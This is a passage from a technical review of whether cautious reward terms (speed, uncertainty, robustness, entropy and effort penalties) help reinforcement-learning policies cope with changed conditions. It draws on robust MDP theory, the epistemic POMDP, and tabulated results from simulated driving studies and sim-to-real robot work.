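The penalty nevertheless helped in most of their experiments. They used 12 sets of recorded data from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On 11 of the 12, MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty. On data recorded while a two-legged walker was being trained, MOPO scored 39.0 and MBPO 22.2, but on one set of data for a hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. The results varied a lot between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

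Two further tests required behaviour missing from the data. In one, the data came from a simulated cheetah that had learned to run, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO's average return was 4,017, against 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In the other, the data came from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's return was 2,531, against 14 for MBPO. A penalty on uncertainty therefore doesn't confine a policy to the behaviour in its data. However, these tests changed the task but not the physics, so they provide little evidence about a change in grip.

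That difference limits the comparison with a speed penalty. MOPO's uncertainty reflects gaps in the data. If all of the data came from dry roads, the networks could make nearly the same predictions about how the car corners at 20 m/s and all be wrong about a wet road, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the risk. A designer who knows that roads get wet can account for that risk with a speed penalty.

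*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) uses such outside knowledge for zero-shot transfer. From an upper limit on how far the new conditions can differ from the training conditions, it builds a deliberately pessimistic substitute for the new conditions. A policy's return in the substitute is then a lower bound on its return in the new conditions. The degree of pessimism affects how close the policy comes to the best possible result, so the paper recommends the least pessimism that still gives a valid bound. On the bend, this means driving at 14.0 m/s, and slowing down further has no benefit.

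### Planning for the worst case

Pessimism has an exact form in the robust Markov decision process. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition function P that the policy might face, and looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of J(π, P)

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) describes this as a game in which an agent picks the actions and an opponent, Nature, picks the least favourable model from the set U. If U contains all three grips on the bend, the agent's best speed is 14.0 m/s. If it contains only 0.9 and 0.6, the best speed is 17.2 m/s. The designer no longer sets λ but has to decide which models to include in U.

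This choice doesn't depend on probabilities, so it can be wasteful. Suppose the grip is 0.4 in only one run in a thousand. A car driving at 17.2 m/s would then score about 17.1 on average, even with a crash scored at −50, but the robust policy would still drive at 14.0 m/s. That may be the right decision when a crash is catastrophic or the probabilities are unknown, but it probably isn't when only a lap time or a delivery schedule is at stake.

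Robust problems are also NP-hard to solve when the uncertainty set is arbitrary, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, which lets the opponent choose the worst transition separately for each state, or for each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a current introduction to the field, explains how the standard algorithms for finding optimal policies carry over under this assumption.

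Rectangularity is a poor assumption for changes in grip. A wet road is usually wet at every bend, so the uncertainty is about a single grip value that stays fixed during the episode. A rectangular set that treats each state separately lets the opponent make the road slippery only where the car is fast, so the resulting policy guards against combinations of conditions that are unlikely to occur together. Grand-Clément also covers several kinds of non-rectangular set, which can describe such links between states but lose some of the convenient properties.

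### Which penalties equal a worst case

Under some conditions, training a policy in a single simulator with an added penalty, called a regulariser, gives the benefit of worst-case planning without searching for the worst transition. Whether a speed penalty has this effect depends on what is uncertain.

If only the reward is uncertain, any speed penalty is equivalent to assuming the worst case. Suppose each step at speed v may reduce the reward r by a hidden amount of up to λv², through fuel use or wear, for example. In the worst case, the full reduction applies at every step, so the reward is exactly r − λv². This is a special case of a theorem in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022). A speed penalty therefore always protects against hidden losses of this kind, but the argument does not cover a loss of grip,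 which changes the transitions.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers that case too. Suppose that for each state and action, the real transition probabilities may differ from the simulated ones by up to β(s, a), where β is the sum of the absolute differences. If the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, the worst case equals ordinary training in the simulator with the penalty

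γ · β(s, a) · ½(highest value − lowest value)

The values here are those of the worst-case problem. Half of β is the error e from the simulator-error bound, so the penalty is the same as before, except that the actual spread of values replaces Vmax.

For a penalty of λv² to be exact, the formula requires the uncertainty about the transitions to grow with the square of speed, and λ to match the spread between the best and the worst value. The second condition explains why the best λ changed in the bend example. When a crash scores −50 instead of −10, the spread is wider, so the same uncertainty justifies a larger penalty. A λ tuned for one reward may therefore not be right for another.

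Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider any penalty that depends only on the policy and the simulator's transitions. They prove that no uncertainty set over transitions makes such a penalty equal to the worst case for rewards in general. This result applies to a hand-written speed penalty, because its average size depends only on how fast the policy drives in the simulator.

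A constant reward shows why. If every step earns 1 point whatever happens, the return is the same on ice as on asphalt, so the worst case is no worse than any other. A speed penalty would still lower the return. Kumar and colleagues' penalty is zero here, because the values have no spread when every state is worth the same. For a particular reward, a speed penalty may still match some worst case, by design or by luck.

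Most of the published equivalences concern regularisers that act on the policy's probabilities and ignore speed. Derman and colleagues prove that regularising the policy in this way is equivalent to assuming the worst case over rewards. For example, if the vector of reward errors in a state can have a length of up to α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two, so the penalty favours mixing actions.

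When the transitions are also uncertain, Derman and colleagues need a second term that depends on the values of the states. They call the result a twice regularised decision process. Kumar and colleagues point out that the uncertainty set behind it is unrealistic because it includes "transitions" whose probabilities do not add up to 1. Their own theorem corrects this.

The practical gain is faster computation. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with their regulariser and 54.8 seconds with a standard worst-case method, and got the same values. But the convergence guarantee covers only small uncertainties. With 25 states and γ = 0.99, the formula limits the uncertainty about the transitions to a radius of about 0.002, far less than the change from a dry road to a wet one near the limit of grip.

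The best-known regulariser of this family is entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for it to the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the bonus is equivalent to a worst case over a set of rewards. For changed transitions they prove less. The maximum-entropy objective is then only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the policy has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

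(1/T) · log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state

T is the number of steps in the episode. The logarithm drops steeply as the reward approaches zero, so very bad steps count for much more. The second term favours states in which the outcome is already uncertain, because an opponent gains less by disturbing them. Eysenbach and Levine state that a maximum-entropy policy is not robust for the reward it trains on. Derman and colleagues add that the proof handles uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions separately, which leaves open what happens when both change.

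In experiments, the entropy bonus helped by making behaviour more varied, which has little to do with caution. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole. An ordinary policy always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy policy used many. When an opponent moved the hole slightly, both succeeded nearly every time. When it moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In a pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with strong disturbances. Varied routes are useful when there is a new obstacle, but they do not improve a car's grip.

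Recent extensions refine these results but do not cover hand-written penalties. Ashlag and colleagues replace randomness in actions with variety in the states the policy visits. They obtain an exact equivalence for rewards and a lower bound for transitions. Their policies also coped better with obstacles on the usual path. However, they show that entropy regularisation can make the worst outcomes arbitrarily worse.

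*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a mapping between convex policy regularisers and worst cases over rewards. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) combines two penalties, one on the opponent for moving the transitions away from the simulator's and one on the policy for departing from a reference policy. The penalty on the policy could count as caution if the reference policy drove slowly, but the result depends on a special linear structure in the transitions.

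### Hedging when the conditions are unknown

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each condition is. A Bayesian argument includes these probabilities and still supports hedging, which means choosing behaviour that is acceptable in many conditions over behaviour that is ideal in one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a map of the zoo or look through the windows of each enclosure, and looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo.

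Reading the map is better in every training zoo, because the policy has learned those maps perfectly. But it will misread some new maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking through the windows is better in new zoos. Maximising the training reward can never lead to that strategy, because it is worse in every training zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal problem. Limited training leaves many possible environments that fit everything the policy has encountered. Suppose one of them is drawn at random at the start of each test episode, with a probability that reflects the evidence. The policy isn't given the environment's identity, so that identity is a hidden part of the state, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects missing knowledge. If the assumed probabilities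 are right, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return in testing.

The bend is a small example in which chance sets the grip, the policy doesn't know it, and the test score is the average over the three possibilities. With a crash scored at −50, the best fixed speed is 14.0 m/s. Training at a grip of 0.9 doesn't show how often the other grips occur, so the designer has to supply the probabilities. A speed penalty is one rough way to build them into the reward.

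A driver who is unsure of the road can do better than just driving slowly, by braking briefly before the bend to feel how the car responds. Knowing the grip raises the average score from 14.0 to 19.2, so the test is worth making if it loses fewer than about 5 points. If the driver already knew the grip, the test would be a waste of time, whatever the grip was. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are wrong in every possible environment.

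Such a policy needs memory, because it has to act on what it has just learned. Ghosh and colleagues show what can happen without memory, using a game in which a policy guesses an image's label until it is right and loses a point for each mistake. A standard policy, trained on a limited set of images, repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. Trying the next most likely label after each mistake would have avoided this without affecting performance in training.

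The argument supports some form of caution but gives little support to a uniform penalty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general-purpose entropy bonus can perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the policy should be in each situation. The same objection applies to a speed penalty, which slows the car equally on a familiar straight and on an unfamiliar bend. Ghosh (2021) notes in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, an article for a wider audience, that an agent can limit its uncertainty by visiting only states in which it is confident about the dynamics. A speed penalty does this only to the extent that high-speed states are the unfamiliar ones.

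Ghosh and colleagues developed a practical method, LEEP, based on the theory. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four, and uses the combination in testing. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP had higher test returns in three games and about the same in the fourth, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the PPO policy got worse on new levels as training continued, and eventually did worse than the untrained policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Because LEEP penalises disagreement, a policy can still act decisively where all four agree.

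Penalising uncertainty does harm when the unfamiliar option is better than expected. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out far more often. An agent with memory and no penalty tries the second machine briefly, then keeps to the better one. This agent loses a little when the second machine is worse but gains a lot when it is better.

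Ni and colleagues extended the approach to 33 sets of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots. Their method, NEUBAY, averages over many plausible simulators and uses no uncertainty penalty. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it achieved the best result so far on seven sets. It did best on data from poor policies, because better behaviour was likely to lie outside that data.

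Whether a car on an unknown road resembles the player at the slot machines depends on how serious a mistake is. The player loses one coin on a bad pull and learns from it. The car could take the bend slightly faster if the grip were higher than expected, but if the grip is lower, it crashes and cannot use what it has learned. This asymmetry justifies slowing down in advance, though the case is weaker for a robot that can stumble, recover and try again.

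## Driving experiments that compare cautious and speed-seeking rewards

A fair test of a speed penalty would train two policies that differ only in their rewards, then compare them on the same task metric in conditions absent from training. Seven driving studies from 2023 to 2026 each meet part of this standard. They mostly varied roads and traffic, not tyre grip, so they do not test the case where theory most clearly favours a speed penalty. In these studies, driving more slowly brought no clear safety benefit by itself, but penalties for specific dangers, such as a short gap to another car, reduced collisions at unfamiliar intersections.

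### Changing only the speed term

In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained policies in highway-env on a four-lane road with a traffic density of 2, then tested them on a five-lane road at densities of 2.5 and 3. They ran each policy 17 times in each condition and counted a run as a success if the car went 30 time steps without a collision.

Two of the policies differed only in whether they received a speed reward. Both received a constant reward for surviving each step, and one also received up to 0.8 for speed, increasing linearly from 20 to 40 m/s. The other is the cautious policy, because removing a speed reward has the same effect as adding a speed penalty of equal size. Two more policies were trained on a reward computed by a language model, one with a speed reward and one without.

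| Training reward | Successes, training traffic | Successes, densest traffic | Distance, training traffic (m) | Distance, densest traffic (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 17 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 610 | 424 |
| Survival and speed | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 930 | 665 |
| Language model only | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 682 | 493 |
| Language model and speed | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 926 | 716 |

In both pairs, the policy with the speed reward had one fewer success in the training traffic and one more in the densest traffic. At the middle density, the survival-only policy and its faster counterpart each succeeded 15 times. A difference of one run in 17 could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the speed term affects crashes in either direction. The drawback of caution is much clearer, since the survival-only car covered about a third less distance in the training traffic than the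 car with the speed reward.

The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With 17 runs, chance alone typically shifts a success rate near 50% by about 12 percentage points. The type of change also matters, because danger in heavy traffic, unlike on a slippery bend, depends mainly on the gaps between cars and their relative speeds. A slow car can still pull out in front of a faster one.

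Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, compared three rewards in a simulator that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each reward adds terms to the one before:

safety = −collision − off-road − red light

navigation = safety − 0.6 · off-route + 0.2 · progress

behaviour = navigation + 0.5 · comfort + 0.3 · min(v / v_limit, 1) − 0.6 · speeding

Every term except the speed ratio is 1 in a step where it applies and 0 otherwise. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", which would give the same reward at every speed below the limit. This is presumably a misprint, since Charraut and colleagues say the term encourages the car to drive at the speed limit. The behaviour reward therefore both encourages speed and penalises speeding.

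Three policies were trained with each reward and tested on recorded scenes kept out of training. The table gives the averages, with distance as a percentage of what the human driver covered in the same scene.

| Training reward | Scenes without a failure | Scenes with a collision | Distance compared with the human driver | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7% | 2.2% | 79% | 57 |
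| Navigation | 97.3% | 1.8% | 165% | 50 |
| Behaviour | 96.2% | 2.5% | 200% | 35 |

Switching from the navigation reward to the behaviour reward increased the distance by about a fifth and the collision rate from 1.8% to 2.5%. This fits the idea that rewarding speed makes a car less safe. However, cars trained on the safety reward were the slowest, and they still collided slightly more often than those trained on the navigation reward.

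The simulator may explain part of this. The other cars repeat their recorded movements and do not react, so a car that drives more slowly than the original human driver can be hit from behind. Charraut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that their best policy collided in 1.74% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.17%. Their comparison of rewards counts all collisions, regardless of fault, which puts slow cars at a disadvantage.

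The behaviour reward also added a bonus for comfort, so speed was not the only thing it changed. That bonus was larger than the speed reward, yet comfort fell to its lowest level. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive for speed overshadowed it. A term's weight in the reward is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the car's behaviour.

These test scenes were new but came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the results mostly show how the rewards compare in familiar kinds of traffic.

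### Avoiding crashes by standing still

A strong enough penalty can produce a car that hardly moves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*. They added obstacles to CarRacing, a simple game in which a car seen from above follows a track. Their cautious reward raised the penalty for being near or over the edge of the track from 1 to 200, and the reward for reaching a new part of the track from 1 to 1.4.

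The effect depended on the learning algorithm. Over 1,000 test episodes, the cautious reward cut the number of times the car left the track from 721 to 5 with PPO, but only from 771 to 769 with DDPG. A third algorithm, DQN, had the best scores overall and never left the track, but Wu and colleagues counted its actions and found that the policy trained on the cautious reward did nothing at every step.

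The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues changed the reward and lengthened the training episodes from 700 to 1,200 steps at the same time, so the reward was not the only difference. They also report no test on a new track.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a much more complex setting (*DriveVLM-RL*). They trained policies with a dozen different rewards in one town of the CARLA simulator, among cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. The table shows the results for four of these rewards at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

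| Training reward | Episodes with a collision | Distance per episode (m) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only | 8% | 14 | 15.2 |
| LORD (avoid scenes that resemble a collision) | 6% | 111 | 15.8 |
| Weighted sum with a speed incentive | 29% | 561 | 25.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL (target speed depends on danger) | 19% | 1,347 | 23.1 |

The first two policies look safest by collisions per episode, but they covered very little ground. The reward with a speed incentive produced the fastest car, but it crashed more often than the DriveVLM-RL car and travelled less than half as far, so neither a bare penalty nor a plain speed incentive worked well.

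Ye and colleagues had used LORD's reward successfully on the highway, where every policy kept the car moving and even the slowest covered more than 600 metres in the training traffic. In a town, a car can stop, and a stationary car probably looks very unlike a collision. A reward that only describes what to avoid must therefore be paired with a separate incentive to move.

### Penalising specific dangers

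A reward can limit its speed penalty to places where there is something the car could hit. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tested such a penalty at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. They trained policies at seven intersections and tested them at three others in the same town.

The experiments compared three rewards. The first covered progress and traffic rules. The second added driving-style terms that encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane and drive at close to 4 m/s, and penalised harsh acceleration, jerk and fast steering. The third added a risk penalty based on the gap to the most dangerous nearby vehicle or obstacle. The policies had the same network, training length and settings, so only the reward differed.

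The risk penalty depends partly on a fixed safety gap and partly on one that grows with speed. For a stationary obstacle, the second gap is the distance the car needs to stop if it first accelerates for a short reaction time ρ:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration and b is a gentle braking rate. With the values Abouelazm and colleagues chose (ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 6 m/s² and b = 4 m/s²), the desired gap is 9.7 metres at 6 m/s and about 4 metres at 3 m/s. The penalty is 1 at contact, falls to about 0.06 at the desired gap, and soon becomes negligible beyond it. A car can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing down near an obstacle, but the penalty does not discourage it from driving at full speed on an empty road.

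For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty instead depends on the time left until a collision, assuming both vehicles accelerate towards each other. It starts when less than 7 seconds remain and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested each policy at traffic densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, measured as a share of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles. Each cell gives the results in that order.

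| Training reward | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Off the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and rules | 34.2 / 26.6 / 21.2 | 42.5 / 55.6 / 61.9 | 23.2 / 17.7 / 16.7 |
| With driving style | 64.0 / 45.5 / 36.3 | 35.5 / 53.9 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| With driving style and risk | 73.1 / 60.6 / 48.4 | 19.6 / 30.5 / 38.8 | 7.3 / 8.9 / 12.8 |

The risk penalty reduced the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points compared with the second reward, a relative reduction of about 40%. The success rate rose by only 12 points because the car left the road more often. It apparently avoided some collisions by swerving too far.

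The car with the risk penalty drove faster on average than the car without it in light traffic (3.47 m/s compared with 3.26) and slower in the densest traffic (2.78 m/s compared with 2.91), so the improvement did not come from slower driving overall. The general terms for speed, smoothness and lane position almost entirely stopped the car from leaving the road but did not reduce collisions in the densest traffic.

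This is the best evidence among these studies that a cautious reward can help on unfamiliar roads, but Abouelazm and colleagues give no results for the training intersections, so readers cannot calculate the generalisation gap. They also do not state the traffic density used in training, so only the intersections were certainly new. When the density doubled, the collision rate roughly doubled with the risk penalty and rose by about three quarters without it. The penalty made the car safer at every density but did not reduce the proportional rise in collisions as traffic got heavier, and a car that crashes in 39% of its attempts is still far from safe.

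Ye and colleagues offer a second comparison, between rewards defined by something to avoid and rewards defined by a goal. They used pretrained models to convert a sentence and a description or picture of a scene into two lists of numbers, whose similarity measures how well the sentence fits the scene. One reward increased as the car's situation became less similar to "a collision is happening", and the other increased as it became more similar to "ego is driving safely", where "ego" means the car.

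They tested both versions with scenes presented as text, video and still images. The table gives the number of successes in 17 runs.

| Form of the scene | Avoid a collision, training traffic | Drive safely, training traffic | Avoid a collision, densest traffic | Drive safely, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Video | 17 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Image | 17 | 12 | 11 | 5 |

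With text and video, the two rewards worked equally well in training, and their results differed only in unfamiliar traffic. Across all three forms, the policies that learned to avoid a collision succeeded in 35 of 51 runs in the densest traffic, compared with 19 of 51 for the others.

In the training traffic, the two text-based cars covered almost the same distance, 682 and 673 metres, so the better policy was not a slower one. Ye and colleagues attribute its advantage to a more accurate reward, because a pretrained model can recognise a collision more easily than something as vague as safe driving. The result supports defining the danger precisely, but it does not show that penalising speed helps or that caution generalises better than ambition.

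Huang and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their reward uses image and language models to give each scene a safety score between 0 and 1, then sets the car's target speed to

target speed = safety score · maximum speed

The car loses reward for driving faster or slower than the target speed, so it does best by driving fast on a clear road and braking when a pedestrian steps into the road. In the training town, this reward balanced avoiding collisions against covering distance better than the alternatives in the table above.

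They then tested the policies in four CARLA towns with different road layouts. In every town, the policy trained with this reward had the lowest average speed at impact. Less severe crashes are valuable, but this is a weaker result than fewer crashes. The rewards also differed in many ways, so the result cannot be attributed to the speed target alone.

### New datasets and unfamiliar drivers

Charraut and colleagues also tested what happens when the whole dataset changes. They trained policies on scenes from the Waymo dataset, the nuPlan dataset or both. The table shows the share of scenes that each policy completed without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light.

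| Training scenes | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Both | 96.2% | 95.4% |

This test shows that policies over-specialise to a dataset and that more varied training largely solves the problem, but it does not show which reward transfers best, because every policy used the navigation reward.

The kinds of failure suggest how much a speed penalty could have helped. When the policy trained on Waymo scenes moved to nuPlan, its collision rate hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%, and its off-road rate rose from 0.8% to 2.7%. It failed in 12.3% of the nuPlan scenes, so it must have run a red light in at least 7.7% of all nuPlan scenes, and driving more slowly does not make a car stop at a red light. A speed penalty might have helped the policy trained on nuPlan more, because its collision rate rose from 2.3% to 7.3% on Waymo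 scenes.

Other drivers' behaviour can also differ from what a policy met in training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a scene. A policy trained this way can come to rely on other drivers behaving as it would. The paper tests for this by putting each policy among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead.

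One experiment compared two rewards, using the same network and 100 billion training steps for each. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The other added several terms, including penalties for harsh acceleration, jerk and poor lane position. The test used 1,000 scenes selected for their difficult interactions between road users.

The policy with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among the rule-based drivers, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The policy with the many-term reward had the same problem, with an even wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar drivers. Penalties on harsh driving therefore did not prevent the policy from over-specialising to familiar drivers.

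However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of those penalties, because the many-term reward also raised the basic collision penalty from 0.5 to 3. It also included a small bonus for moving rather than a penalty on speed. The comparison is therefore evidence against expecting a long list of sensible driving terms to fix the problem, but it provides little evidence about a speed penalty by itself.

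A closer test of caution used another policy, which takes the reward weights as an input so that it can switch between driving styles. The cautious style required the car to reach the goal at less than 5 m/s, compared with 20 m/s in the normal style, and had larger penalties for harsh driving but the same collision penalty. Among the unfamiliar rule-based drivers, the cautious style caused slightly more collisions than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself provoke dangerous situations. The aggressive style had the most collisions, but it also had a much smaller collision penalty, so speed may not be the only reason.

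The value of caution also depended on how demanding the traffic was. Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM, a conservative rule-based planner that cannot change lanes. To score well on their scale of 0 to 100, the car had to reach its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. In randomly chosen scenes with rule-based traffic, PDM scored 63.7 and the policy learned with the simple reward scored 58.8. In the difficult scenes, PDM scored 24.0 and the learned policy scored 46.7. A planner that always waits for a safe gap does well on an ordinary road but may never get through a crowded junction.

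### The case for a simpler reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* against rewards that add up many terms. Such a reward can have a local optimum, a poor way of driving that any small change makes worse. Their example is Roach, a driving policy whose reward adds up terms for the right speed, position and direction. A car stopped at a red light earns the full reward for speed because the right speed there is zero. Some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

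Their own reward has one main term, the share of the route that the car completes in each step:

reward = route completed · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

Each factor p is 1 when the car obeys a rule and less than 1 when it breaks that rule, for example by exceeding the speed limit. A serious failure such as a collision ends the episode, and colliding or running a red light also incurs a further deduction T of 1. The car can earn reward for each part of the route only once, so it gains nothing by waiting.

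The researchers used PPO to train driving policies with each reward in the CARLA simulator, and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of samples used for each policy update. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
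| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion with factors | 21 | 38 |

The sum of terms scored higher than the simpler reward with small batches, but its score fell sharply with large ones because on many routes the car stood still and collected its rewards for position and direction. Large batches make it practical to train on many computers at once, so the policy with the simpler reward could be trained on far more data. With 300 million samples, its score reached 64.

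This result is a strong argument against complicated sums but not an argument against speed penalties, because Jaeger and colleagues kept a penalty for speeding and changed only how it enters the reward. If a car completes 0.1% of the route in a step while speeding, and the factor for speeding is 0.5, it earns 0.05 instead of 0.1, which is still more than it would earn by standing still. Multiplying therefore avoids the standstill that a large subtracted penalty can cause, as the linear penalty did in the bend example.

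Jaeger and colleagues did not train a policy without the speeding factor, so the factor's effect is unknown. They also trained and tested in the same towns, and say they have not studied new ones. Their experiment shows which reward is easier to optimise at scale, but not which produces policies that perform better when conditions change.

Jaeger and colleagues also compared their policy with PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. PDM-Lite scored 73 and averaged 12.5 km/h, while their policy scored 64 and averaged 16.4 km/h. They think PDM-Lite's low speed may help it avoid collisions. But PDM-Lite also receives information about the coming traffic scenario that a real car would not have, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its higher score comes from driving slowly.

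The reversal between small and large batches also makes the other studies' results less certain. Abouelazm and colleagues used the same training settings for every reward, which is the natural way to isolate the reward's effect, but those settings may have suited one reward better than another. A stronger test would tune the settings for each reward separately or repeat the comparison under several settings.

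### Results by type of penalty and type of change

| Study | Penalty or cautious term | Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Speed reward removed, nothing else changed | Extra lane and denser traffic, both unseen | No clear difference in crashes; about a third less distance in training traffic |
| Ye and colleagues | Reward for avoiding a collision instead of driving safely | Extra lane and denser traffic, both unseen | 35 successes in 51 runs against 19 in the densest traffic |
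| Charraut and colleagues | Penalties only, compared with added rewards for progress, speed and comfort | New scenes from the same dataset | Fewest collisions with the progress reward; more with penalties only or with added speed and comfort terms |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Penalty on short gaps and imminent collisions | New intersections, three traffic densities | Collisions down by 21 percentage points on average; more cars off the road |
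| Huang and colleagues | Target speed that falls with perceived danger; other terms also differed | Four new towns | Lowest impact speed in every new town |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Penalties on harsh driving and poor lane position, with a larger collision penalty | Unfamiliar rule-based drivers | Wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar drivers |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Cautious style with a low arrival speed | Unfamiliar rule-based drivers | Slightly more collisions than the normal style |
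| Wu and colleagues | Larger penalty near the edge of the track; longer episodes | No new track reported | Large improvement with one algorithm, almost none with another, and a policy that took no action with the third |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Speeding reduces the reward for progress by a factor | None; same towns in training and test | Better than a sum of terms with large batches, worse with small ones |

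## Effort and smoothness penalties in robots sent from simulation to hardware

The driving studies mostly changed the roads and traffic but not the cars' physics. A controller trained in simulation and then run on a real robot has to cope with different physics. The motors respond late, the joints have friction that the simulator left out, and the feet strike the ground differently. Penalising a behaviour should help if the simulator's errors grow with that behaviour. Controllers trained with penalties on effort, abrupt commands or hard impacts have often worked on hardware where others failed. But few experiments changed only the penalty, and in the comparison that comes closest, rewards for good posture probably mattered more than smoothness.

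### The usual penalties and the physics behind them

A walking robot's policy typically outputs a target angle for each joint many times per second, and a simple controller converts the distance from the target into motor torque. In simulation, a policy can gain by switching these targets very quickly. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti, 2019) attributes this to simplifications in simulators, which usually leave out delays, flexible parts and Coulomb friction, the roughly constant resistance of one surface sliding on another. Simulators also let motors change torque instantly, whereas a real motor has limited bandwidth and cannot follow commands that change too fast. The same rapid commands can make a real robot oscillate.

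In the table, τ stands for the joint torques, a for the policy's action, F for the force on a foot and λ for the penalty weight.

| Penalty on | Typical amount subtracted per step | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | λ · Σ τ² | High torque strains the motors and jerks the joints |
| Energy | λ · \|torque × joint speed\| | High power heats the motors and lowers the battery's voltage |
| Change of action | λ · Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Slow or delayed motors cannot follow abrupt commands |
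| Joint speed | λ · \|joint speed\| | Motors have less torque available at high speed |
| Joint acceleration | λ · Σ (joint acceleration)² | Sudden movements make flexible parts vibrate |
| Impact force | λ · max(0, F − limit)² | Simulated contact is unreliable in hard impacts, which can also damage the robot |

The weights of different penalties are not comparable because the penalised quantities have different units. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weight of 0.1 for change of action and 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. On a robot with 12 joints, an action change of 0.15 per joint would subtract 0.027 from the reward, and an acceleration of 100 radians per second squared per joint would subtract 0.03, so the two penalties can be about equally strong.

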